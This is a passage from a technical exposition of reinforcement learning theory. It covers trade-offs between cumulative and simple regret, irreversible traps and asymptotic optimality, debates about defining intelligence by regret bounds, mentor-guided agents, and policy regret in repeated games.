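A cleverer strategy can improve on both players, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that the conflict doesn't go away. Suppose a player's cumulative regret is at most $C f(n)$ whatever set of machines they face, where each machine pays 1 or 0, $f$ is some function of the number of pulls, and $C$ may depend on the machines. Now take any set of at least three such machines whose payoff probabilities are all different and all below 1. For some order of these machines, and some constant $D$ that doesn't depend on $n$,

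$$r_n \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D f(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best machine and the second best. The lower the cumulative regret that the player guarantees, the higher this floor under simple regret. It holds however the player chooses the recommendation.

To see why, take machines that pay with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a player whose regret never exceeds $R$ on average. If the best machine were broken and never paid, the middle machine would be the best, and each pull of the broken one would lose 0.5. The player could therefore pull the broken machine at most $2R$ times on average. But a working machine could also pay nothing before the player gives up on it, and the chance of this is at least $0.4^{2R}$.

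The worst machine can also have a run of blanks. While the best machine looks broken, each pull of the worst one loses 0.1 relative to the middle one, so a player who must keep the average loss to at most $R$ can pull the worst one at most $10R$ times on average. The chance that all of these pulls are blanks is at least $0.6^{10R}$.

If both runs happen, the player has seen only blanks from the best machine and the worst, so swapping the two would leave the data and the recommendation unchanged. The recommendation is therefore wrong in at least one of the two arrangements, and in both if the player recommends the middle machine.

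This argument also explains why the conditions are there. Reordering the machines rules out a player who always recommends the left one and happens to be right. The middle machine is needed because it makes each pull of the other two add to the regret. The machines must sometimes fail to pay, because one that always pays can never look broken.

The proof is not meant to give a realistic number. In this example the floor is about $0.05 \times 0.001^{R}$, which is already below $10^{-31}$ when $R$ is 10. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, give a more informative exchange rate, which also covers two machines. Suppose a player facing $L$ machines, with payoffs between 0 and 1, keeps the chance of a wrong recommendation below $e^{-\varphi}/4$ whenever the best machine leads by at least $\Delta$. Then in some such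 game the player's cumulative regret is at least

$$\frac{(L-1)\,\varphi}{8\Delta}.$$

For two machines and a gap of 0.1, a player with an error rate of 0.07% must have a regret of at least 7 in some game, and each further tenfold reduction in the error rate raises this minimum by about 3. The alternating player's loss of 50 is well above the minimum.

With more options, an agent must accept greater losses to be confident that it has found the best one. Zhong and colleagues imagine a company that wants to find the best of ten vaccine designs while protecting the people it tests them on. If the company wants at most a 1% chance of choosing wrongly whenever the best design leads by at least 10 percentage points, then in at least one case it must give up at least 36 successes during testing. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises that minimum by another 26.

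### Polynomial and exponential improvement

The conflict shows up most clearly in how fast the recommendation improves as the number of pulls grows. If cumulative regret grows as $\ln n$, the best possible rate for a player who has to learn whatever the machines pay, the floor becomes

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\ln n} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,n^{-D}.$$

If a player's cumulative regret grows only logarithmically, its simple regret can fall only as a fixed power of $n$. Such a player makes only about $\ln n$ pulls of a machine that looks bad. The chance that a good machine looks bad for $s$ pulls falls exponentially with $s$, but when $s$ grows only as $\ln n$, that chance falls only as a power of $n$.

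A player who divides the pulls equally among $K$ machines gives each of them $n/K$, so the evidence about every machine grows in proportion to $n$. Bubeck and colleagues show that if this player recommends the machine with the highest average, and $n$ is a multiple of $K$,

$$r_n \le \sum_{i} \Delta_i\, e^{-\Delta_i^2 n/K}.$$

Doubling the number of pulls roughly squares a small error rate. With 2,000 pulls instead of 1,000, the alternating player is wrong about three times in a million. If the error rate fell as $1/n$, doubling the pulls would only halve it.

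The UCB rule falls between these extremes, and adjusting its parameter $\alpha$ moves it from one towards the other. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues study, the bonus for uncertainty is $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/N_i}$. If the player recommends the most-pulled machine, simple regret eventually falls at least as fast as $n^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 improves the guaranteed rate from $n^{-2}$ to $n^{-4}$, but also makes the main term of the bound on cumulative regret 50% larger.

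The rule for choosing the final machine can also slow the improvement. Thompson sampling, another low-regret method, draws a plausible payoff rate for each machine from its current beliefs and pulls the machine with the highest draw. Kaufmann's *Solving Pure Exploration Problems in Bandits and Beyond* considers a player who uses Thompson sampling and then recommends a machine at random, with probability proportional to how often they pulled it. The bound on the error rate after $n$ pulls falls only as $\ln n/n$.

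For the two slot machines, the UCB guarantee with $\alpha=2$ starts to apply after about 15,500 pulls. At that point it limits simple regret to about $3\times10^{-8}$, while the bound for alternating is about $2\times10^{-35}$. Although the ratio between these bounds is enormous, the difference is too small to matter in practice when choosing an algorithm for this problem. Bubeck and colleagues say that readers should treat their lower bound as an asymptotic result, and that simple regret is often below computer precision by the time uniform exploration does better.

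### Small and moderate numbers of pulls

With a moderate number of pulls and many machines, a low-regret rule can give a better recommendation than uniform exploration. Suppose that, of 20 machines, one is best, another is worse by $\Delta$ and the other 18 are worse by $2\Delta$. Uniform exploration gives 90% of its pulls to the 18 machines that are easiest to rule out. The number of pulls needed to rule out a machine grows as one over the square of its gap from the best machine. Dividing the pulls accordingly would give about 15% to each of the two leading machines and about 4% to each of the rest. UCB moves towards this allocation because it soon concentrates on machines that look good.

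Bubeck and colleagues tested this by simulating two sets of 20 machines, with 10,000 runs for each. Up to about 80 pulls, or four per machine, the results were unclear, and uniform exploration could do as well as UCB. At moderate numbers of pulls, UCB gave better recommendations in both cases. Recommending the machine with the highest average worked better in practice than recommending the most-pulled one, although their proofs favoured the most-pulled one. These results may help to explain why Go programs did well with rules designed to keep losses low while learning, since the programs have many candidate moves and limited time to examine them.

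Uniform exploration is a useful benchmark but rarely the best way to find a good option. Sequential Halving, which Zhao and colleagues analyse, splits the budget into equal rounds and drops the worse half of the machines after each one. With 16 machines and 1,600 pulls, there are four rounds of 400 pulls, and each remaining machine gets 25 pulls in the first round, then 50, 100 and 200. The two finalists get 375 pulls each, instead of 100 under uniform exploration. Successive Rejects, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, drops one machine at a time, and its simple regret falls exponentially at nearly the best possible rate. Neither method is designed to keep cumulative regret low. Sequential Halving always spends a fixed share of its budget on machines that already look poor, so its losses grow in proportion to the budget.

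The conflict also nearly disappears if we judge players by their worst case over all payoff rates. No method can then guarantee a simple regret below order $\sqrt{K/n}$, and both UCB and uniform exploration come within a logarithmic factor of that bound. Uniform exploration loses its exponential advantage because the hardest gap for a given $n$ is so small that even $n$ pulls barely reveal it. Low regret therefore conflicts with good recommendations mainly on problems where the gaps are large enough to detect.

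### Shorter experiments at little extra cost

Many companies want to keep losses low during an experiment and also decide quickly which option to deploy. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, cite Google Analytics and the clothing service Stitch Fix, which have used Thompson sampling to compare options before deploying one to everybody. Thompson sampling keeps losses low but is slow to gather the evidence needed for that decision.

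A comparison of two machines shows why. How precisely we can estimate their difference depends on the number of pulls of both. If the better machine already gets nearly all of them, more pulls of it add almost nothing. Suppose we want as much precision as 100 pulls of the worse machine would give if we already knew the better machine's rate. With equally noisy payoffs and a gap of 0.1, the requirements are:

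| Share of pulls on the better machine | Pulls of the worse machine | Total pulls | Payoffs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 20 |
| 90% | 111 | 1,111 | 11 |
| 99% | 101 | 10,101 | 10 |

Lowering the better machine's share of plays from 99% to 90% makes the experiment a ninth as long and loses only one more payoff. A real player doesn't know in advance which machine is better, but can approximate such a split as evidence comes in.

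Qin and Russo do this with top-two Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws from its beliefs until two different options have ranked best, then tries the first with probability $\beta$ and the second otherwise. At $\beta=1$ this is ordinary Thompson sampling. In a simulation with six options and a population of 100 million, lowering $\beta$ made the experiment far shorter and had a negligible effect on total regret, which includes losses after deployment.

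Qin and Russo also proved that, for very large populations, the best way to divide pulls among the inferior options is the same whether one wants low regret or a short experiment. The two aims differ only in the share of pulls that should go to the best option. This conflict is much milder than that between the alternating and committing players. However, the result assumes that the benefit of choosing the right option far outweighs the drawbacks of the experiment. They say it doesn't apply to small populations or to differences that are almost too small to detect, where deploying an inferior option quickly may be better than a long search.

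### States that a good policy rarely visits

In a Markov decision process, the agent may also have to take inferior actions to reach the states it needs to learn about. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) shows this with a small episodic example. In the starting state, the best action leads to a common state with probability $1-p$ and to a rare state with probability $p$. An inferior action always leads to the rare state. The agent has to find the best action in both later states.

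An agent with low regret mostly takes the best action at the start, so it reaches the rare state in only about a fraction $p$ of its episodes. If the actions there differ in value by $\Delta_2$, telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta_2^2$ visits, and therefore about $1/(p\Delta_2^2)$ episodes. An agent that deliberately takes the inferior action at the start needs only about $1/\Delta_2^2$ episodes. With $p=0.01$ and $\Delta_2=0.1$, the low-regret agent needs 10,000 episodes and the other agent needs 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wagenmaker and colleagues allow the low-regret agent any method of choosing its final policy from its data, so a better method can't avoid the delay.

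They measure the difficulty of finding the best policy in a particular environment by

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Bigl[\,\max_{\pi}\ \min_{s,a}\ q_{\pi,h}(s,a)\,\Delta_h(s,a)^2\Bigr]^{-1},$$

where $q_{\pi,h}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, $\Delta_h(s,a)$ is the loss from that action, and the minimum is over inferior actions. The formula assumes a single best action in each state. For each step, the maximum picks the exploration policy that makes the hardest action to test as easy to test as possible. That policy doesn't need to earn any reward. In a bandit, the formula reduces to the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the inferior machines.

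Their algorithm, MOCA, comes close to this level of difficulty when the required accuracy is high. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, treats each state as a separate bandit and eliminates actions that prove inferior. To reach the right states, it replaces the real reward with an artificial one, which is 1 for a state and action it needs to try and 0 otherwise, and runs a low-regret algorithm on that. So low-regret algorithms are still useful for exploration, provided the reward is for reaching informative states.

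In the worst case, low-regret algorithms remain optimal for finding a good policy, and MOCA's guarantee is weaker than the best possible by a factor of up to about $H^2$. The advantage of deliberate exploration also depends on how close to optimal the final policy must be. In the example with the rare state, taking the wrong action there loses 0.1 in one episode out of 100, an average of 0.001 per episode. An engineer who can accept that loss doesn't need to explore the rare state. For a second family of environments, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that as the permitted shortfall shrinks, the number of episodes a low-regret agent needs grows at least as fast as one over the shortfall, while the number MOCA needs stops growing.

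The low-regret agent isn't wrong to wait if its episodes take place in the real world. If the inferior action at the start loses 0.5 each time, the 100 deliberate visits lose 50 in total. An agent that waits for 10,000 episodes gets about the same number of visits by chance, and loses at most 10 in the meantime from its ignorance of the rare state. In a simulator, where only the number of episodes matters, waiting makes learning 100 times slower. Deliberate visits are this easy only because each episode ends with a reset.

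## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A player who pulls the worse slot machine can pull the better one next time, but after some mistakes an agent gets no second attempt. Measures of learning differ sharply in how they count these mistakes.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons at its first step. One button gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other gives 0. The agent cannot tell the buttons apart beforehand, and no later action changes the reward, so the wrong button leads to a trap.

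There are two possible environments, one where the left button is good and one where the right button is good. After $m$ steps, an agent that presses the left button has a regret of 0 in the first and $m$ in the second. If the agent instead presses left with probability $p$, its expected regret is $(1-p)m$ in the first environment and $pm$ in the second. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more.

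So no learning algorithm has sublinear regret in both environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses this example, from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, to show that sublinear regret is impossible in general environments. Any class that contains both environments is unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments. Better reasoning would not help, because the agent's first evidence comes from the press itself.

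The result also depends on what counts as ignorance. Suppose the machine flips a fair coin after the press to decide which button is good. The agent's situation feels the same, but there is now only one environment, and even a policy chosen with full knowledge of it has an expected reward of only 0.5 per step. The agent's expected regret is therefore 0 whichever button it presses. Expected regret includes reward lost because the agent didn't know facts used to choose the benchmark policy, but not reward lost to chance.

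### Grading the wrong press

Suppose an agent has pressed the wrong button. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right button was worth 10 at the start.

| Measure | Wrong button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mistakes in Kakade's count | 1 | 0 |
| Shortfall from the best available value after the press | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the outcome | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Value of the final policy in a fresh copy of the game | 10 | 10 |

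After an agent presses the wrong button and loses all future reward, its regret keeps growing because the benchmark policy pressed the right button and goes on collecting rewards. In Kakade's count, the press is a mistake at any margin below 10, but nothing after it is, because even a perfect agent would then earn nothing. The outcome's score reflects the loss because permanent reward ranks above permanent loss.

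The last row assumes that the agent has learned from the result which button is good. It would choose correctly in a fresh copy of the game, so its simple regret there is 0. A static score can therefore leave out the loss entirely if it is based on how the finished policy would perform from the starting state instead of on what happened.

Pressing the wrong button here is bad luck, so the resulting regret is weak evidence about the agent's ability. Skill matters if the agent can first spend one step reading a manual that identifies the good button. An agent that reads the manual has a regret of 1 in either environment, while one that always presses left immediately still has a regret of 0 or $m$. Worst-case regret therefore distinguishes the careful agent from the reckless one.

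Kakade's count of mistakes does not favour the careful agent. Reading the manual delays every reward by a step, so the careful agent's value at the start is 9 instead of 10. At a margin of 0.5, that is one mistake in each environment. The reckless agent makes one mistake in one environment and none in the other. Both agents therefore make at most one mistake, and if the environments are equally likely, the reckless agent makes fewer on average.

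### How standard theory excludes traps

Most regret bounds rest on assumptions that exclude the two-button example. The bound for UCRL2 requires a finite diameter, which the example lacks because there is no route back from the wrong button. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, discuss this assumption as ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. They point out that such an environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

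Episodes have the same effect. If the two-button game restarts every 20 steps and the same button is good each time, an agent that presses the wrong one in the first episode loses 20 rewards. It then presses the right one in every later episode, so its regret stays at 20 however many episodes it plays.

Methods based on simplified assumptions often still work tolerably when the assumptions fail. For instance, an algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse with real noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that relies on this assumption can ignore exactly the failures that matter most.

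Optimistic algorithms can lead an agent into mistakes that it cannot undo. Suppose a familiar action earns 0.8 per step, which makes it worth 8, and the agent has never opened a certain door. R-MAX gives the door a value of 10, so the agent goes through. If the door leads to a trap with no reward, the agent loses 0.8 per step forever, yet R-MAX's PAC-MDP guarantee still holds.

### Asymptotic optimality

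One can also drop the assumption and ask for less. Leike studies environments that never reset and in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. Value here means the expected discounted reward divided by the total discount weight of the remaining steps, which keeps it between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$, which in this literature may depend on the whole history and so includes what this reference calls a learning algorithm, is asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment $\mu$ in it,

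$$V^{\star}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$.

The definition has several versions. The strong version requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires the same of the gap's average over time. The "in mean" version requires the expected gap to go to zero. This last version resembles a PAC guarantee in that the agent eventually meets any margin and any permitted probability of failure, but it sets no bound on how long that takes.

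Both values in the formula start from the agent's actual history. Once an agent has pressed the wrong button, all its actions are equally bad, so it is optimal from then on. The definition also ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent may act at random for a billion steps and still satisfy it.

Asymptotic optimality is still a demanding condition in environments this general, but some agents meet it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends Thompson sampling from slot machines to whole environments. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon (here, long enough to cover nearly all the remaining discount weight), and then draws again. The paper proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class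 that contains the true environment. In the two-button example, with equal prior probabilities, the agent presses the wrong button half the time, and the theorem holds whichever button it presses.

### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Leike points out that it even forces the agent to explore them, because any of them might hide a large reward. He concludes that an agent in an environment with traps either gets caught in one or isn't asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord.

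Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this. Suppose an agent has tried some course of action 100 times with poor results, and never tries it again although it keeps getting the opportunity. There is another computable environment that would have produced the same history, but in which the 101st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent's value would be below the optimum by at least some fixed amount each time it passed up this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment therefore has to make the 101st attempt, and by the same argument, it must then make another.

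The argument depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum. Without this assumption, the agent might lose almost nothing by passing up the imagined reward.

If one of these courses of action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent at each attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a million attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million. It is certain to be destroyed eventually unless the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because for an advanced agent in the real world that would mean a great loss of ability.

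The theorem covers strong asymptotic optimality, and a slightly weaker version covers the weak kind. It applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so it doesn't cover a robot whose designers have excluded the possibility that driving off a cliff will be rewarded on the 101st attempt. It also doesn't establish how soon the destruction comes. But it strengthens the case against sublinear regret as a goal in dangerous environments. Theorists already knew that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. The theorem shows that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement under which the agent only has to do as well as it still can, leads to the agent's destruction.

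A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under a prior, can avoid such mistakes by giving up exploration. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to its never giving any reward and one quarter to its giving 1 from the first step. The agent should explore early, because trying the second action once at the start, and returning to the first if it fails, has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

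Suppose, though, that the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns probability 102/103 to the action never paying. Another attempt would give up a certain 0.5 for something worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop trying it. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent will miss half of the available reward at every step from then on. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but its decision was reasonable given what it knew.

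### When mistakes become cheap

Leike's main result on regret identifies environments where the two standards agree. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{\star}_{\mu}}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{\star}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{\star}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The first term is the value available at step $t$ to an agent that has followed the optimal policy $\pi^{\star}_{\mu}$ from the start. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy until then and now switches to $\pi^{\star}_{\mu}$. In a recoverable environment the difference shrinks to zero over time, even for the worst policy. The two-button environments are not recoverable because the difference is always 1.

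Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting as well as the environment. Suppose the agent can undo any mistake by walking back for ten steps without reward, after which it again gets a reward of 1 per step. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 65% of the remaining value during those ten steps, however late it makes the mistake. The environment is therefore not recoverable, although it contains no trap.

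The result is different if the agent becomes more patient over time. In one of Leike's examples, step $t$ has weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The same ten-step walk loses the agent about 39% of the remaining value at step 100, 5% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. Recovery always takes ten steps, but the agent looks further ahead as time passes. At step 10,000, 95% of the remaining weight lies in roughly the next 600 steps, and at step 1,000,000, in roughly the next 6,000.

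Leike proved that an agent has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discounting meets three conditions. Every step must have a positive weight, the weights must never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the number of steps taken so far. An agent that gave some steps no weight could lose reward on them without reducing its discounted reward. If the weights rose and fell, it could make its worst mistakes when they were low. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its time exploring.

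The proof combines two comparisons. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent's value approaches the best value available from where it is. Recoverability means that this approaches the best value available to an agent that made no mistakes. So, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a step $t_0$ after which the agent's expected value is within $\varepsilon$ of what any competing policy would have. The last step turns this statement about discounted value into one about undiscounted regret:

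$$R_m \le t_0+\varepsilon m+c\,H_m(\varepsilon),$$

where $c$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and is close to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small. The first term allows the agent to lose everything before $t_0$, and the second allows a loss of $\varepsilon$ per step. In the third, $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after $m$ that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. It is there because values near the end of the period include rewards that come later. Dividing by $m$ leaves only $\varepsilon$ in the limit, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like.

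Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in recoverable environments. But the theorem doesn't specify how large $t_0$ is, so it can't be used to predict regret over any particular period. Leike and colleagues also show that the converse is false. Their example is a player like the earlier one who pulls the worse slot machine only at pulls 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The player's regret is logarithmic, but with a fixed discount factor the gap in value at those pulls never shrinks.

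### Linear regret without ignorance

In an environment that isn't recoverable, even an agent that knows everything can have linear regret. Leike explains that this is because the optimal policy maximises discounted reward while regret adds up rewards without discounting, so a short-sighted choice can lead to a permanent loss.

The three-route environment from the first section shows how this can happen if an agent can't change routes later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second route is slightly better than the third, so an agent that maximises discounted reward takes it and earns 10 per step instead of 11. After 1,000 steps, it has earned 984 less reward than it would have on the third route, and the gap grows by 1 with every further step.

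This agent has nothing to learn and makes no error by its own standard. It has regret because it weights later rewards differently from the measure. If the agent could switch routes, and its horizon grew over time, it would eventually take the better one.

### Should intelligence come with a guarantee?

Given these results, one can either restrict the class of environments until a guarantee becomes possible, or give up the guarantee and ask the agent only to make the best decision it can with its current beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of AI alignment, defended the first option in 2018 when she proposed defining intelligence by a regret bound. A critic argued for the second.

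The critic began by objecting that people avoid some traps by thinking, not just by learning from experience. We can't start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence, for example, so we have to get such decisions right the first time. But an algorithm guaranteed to behave optimally in every environment of a broad class has to test its hypotheses. If it gives a 5% probability to the idea that a nuclear war would do good overall, and acts on hypotheses sampled from its beliefs, it may have a 5% chance of starting one each time it samples. Kosoy used the two buttons to ask what assumption would rule out one of the versions, since no learnable class can contain both. The critic would rule out neither, and concluded that asymptotic guarantees suit bounded tasks, in which an agent can fail and try again, and that large irreversible decisions call for maximising expected utility under a fixed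 prior.

Kosoy disputed the contrast between thinking and learning, because "learning" here only means that the agent doesn't know the environment at the start. The agent may still reason about it in any way. Kosoy also disputed that a learning algorithm must test every dangerous idea. A suitable algorithm might drop the unlikely hypothesis about nuclear war at the outset, though Kosoy only sketched how this might work.

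Kosoy's main argument was that a definition of intelligence should explain why intelligence succeeds in our world. An agent that maximises expected utility does well on average over its prior, but may do very badly in a particular world. If it thinks it plausible that raising its left arm leads to permanent loss, it will never raise the arm and never find out otherwise. Human intelligence, by contrast, evolved in a fairly narrow environment but works in many others, and general intelligence outcompetes fixed instincts. If intelligence meant only doing well on average over some prior, this success would look like a coincidence. Kosoy therefore wanted a definition under which an intelligent agent does well in every environment of some natural class, and an explanation of why our world belongs to that class. One suggested reason was that a single person or a small group can rarely lead all of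 humanity into a trap. Another was that each new part of the world becomes safe to explore once we have studied the earlier parts.

The critic replied that evolution selects from many priors those that work, so an evolved agent's good prior is no coincidence. But the critic conceded that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesian reasoning alone can't do so. The critic was less persuaded by the suggested assumptions, objecting that most species that ever lived have died out and that assuming the environment is generally safe is no substitute for knowing how it works.

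Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask which limit the guarantee uses. Leike's asymptotic optimality lets time go to infinity while the agent keeps its past mistakes. Kosoy agreed that this gives up most of the utility, and instead took the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Let $U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$ be the discounted reward from the very first step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_\gamma$ be the algorithm's behaviour when set for discount factor $\gamma$. The requirement for each environment $\mu$ in the class is

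$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\left(\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\gamma}_{\mu}[U_\gamma]\right)=0.$$

An agent that loses the first ten steps of reward to a mistake loses 65% of the total when $\gamma$ is 0.9, 10% when it is 0.99 and 1% when it is 0.999. Pressing the wrong button loses all of the reward at every discount factor. In Kosoy's limit, where $\gamma$ approaches 1, the share lost to a mistake that the agent can undo therefore shrinks to zero, but the share lost to a trap does not. The argument that asymptotic guarantees make traps harmless applies to Leike's limit but not to Kosoy's.

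The critic is still right that a guarantee limited to environments without serious traps doesn't tell us how the agent will behave if the real one contains them, and no one in the exchange proved that ours doesn't. But maximising expected utility doesn't solve the two-button problem either, since it allows the agent to press either button and gives it only an even chance. In harder cases, which action maximises expected utility depends on the prior, so little can be said in general about how far a Bayesian agent will explore or how much it will learn. The discussion in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online post about the result of Cohen and colleagues, also makes this point.

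The same post recommends that agents leave exploration to a person or some other trusted party. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee, which is more likely to let a mentor choose its action the more it expects to learn from that choice. They proved that, if its effective horizon stays bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. They also report a result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many, fully observable states. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, an agent can keep its total regret finite by copying only what it has seen the mentor do in the same state.

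In the two-button example, a mentor can reliably save the agent from the trap only if they know which button is good. Otherwise, they can only guess. Mentee's guarantee allows for this by comparing the agent with its mentor instead of with the best possible policy, so Mentee doesn't have to find a reward that the mentor would never have reached.

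## The policy an agent is compared with

The choice of benchmark matters as much for ordinary learners as for Mentee. The same play can have high, low or negative regret depending on the benchmark, so choosing the benchmark is part of deciding what counts as ability.

### Three benchmarks for the same play

Suppose the left slot machine pays with probability 0.6 on odd-numbered pulls and 0.4 on even-numbered ones, and the right machine does the reverse. The optimal policy alternates, starting on the left, and earns 600 payoffs in 1,000 pulls on average. The best fixed action, staying with either machine, earns 500. The benchmark can also be the best policy in a limited set. If the set contains the two fixed choices and the rule "switch after a payoff, stay after a blank", the best policy is the switching rule, which plays the better machine 60% of the time and earns about 520.

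A player who collects 510 payoffs has a regret of 90 against the optimal policy, −10 against the best fixed action and 10 against the limited set.

A demanding benchmark can make regret meaningless. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, before the game, whether each machine pays on each pull. No player can expect more than 500 payoffs, but the best sequence of choices in hindsight collects about 750, because on three-quarters of the pulls at least one machine pays. The player's regret of 250 is not due to a lack of skill. The best single machine in hindsight collects only about 509, and some algorithms come close to this benchmark however the payoffs were chosen. But this benchmark is undemanding when there is a pattern to find, since a player who never notices that the machines alternate has no regret against it.

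### When the environment reacts

Comparing a player with a fixed action in hindsight usually assumes that each action's payoffs would have been the same whatever the player did. This is reasonable for slot machines but not for opponents who respond to the player's actions.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the problem. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

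A player who always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later one, a total of 200.8 over 1,000 rounds. The opponent cooperates once and defects 999 times. Against that fixed sequence of moves, always cooperating would have earned 0.6 in total, so the player has no regret. But if the player had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have too, and the player would have earned 600.

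Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to account for such reactions. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward at round $t$, which may depend on all the player's actions so far. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, is

$$R_T=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right],$$

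while policy regret is

$$P_T=\max_a\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(u_t(a,\dots,a)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The opponent reacts to the player's actual actions in the first formula, even though the benchmark's actions are different, and to the benchmark's actions in the second.

| Player's rule | Reward in 1,000 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |
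| Always cooperate | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The cooperator's ordinary regret grows linearly, but no player can keep earning 1 per round against tit for tat, so this regret does not indicate a failure. The defector's policy regret does indicate one, because a better result was available throughout. No player can keep both kinds of regret low here. Defecting in a given round earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does in that round, so a player with low ordinary regret has to defect nearly always, which gives it high policy regret.

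*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) uses a game to prove that the two measures can conflict in this way. The reward depends on the player's previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action earns 0.5 and switching earns 1. If they were different, the player earns nothing. A player who alternates soon stops earning anything, but has almost no ordinary regret because any other choice would also have earned nothing. The 2012 paper describes an algorithm that reduces its regret this way as "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

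This also matters for algorithm design. *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) reports that earlier algorithms for combining experts' advice converged to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's algorithm accounts for the long-term effect of its actions on the opponent and can bring about cooperation.

### Opponents with limited memory

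No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent who remembers all of the agent's past actions. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who punishes one particular first action forever. As in the two-button problem, the mistake adds little to ordinary regret because every later choice earns the same.

A guarantee becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the last $m$ actions. The player can then repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and give the learning algorithm only the average reward for the block. With blocks of 100 rounds against tit for tat, a block of cooperation after defection averages 0.594 per round, while a block of defection after cooperation averages 0.208, so the algorithm learns to cooperate.

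If the original algorithm has a regret of at most $\sqrt J$ over $J$ rounds, its policy regret with blocks is at most

$$\sqrt{\tau T}+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau.$$

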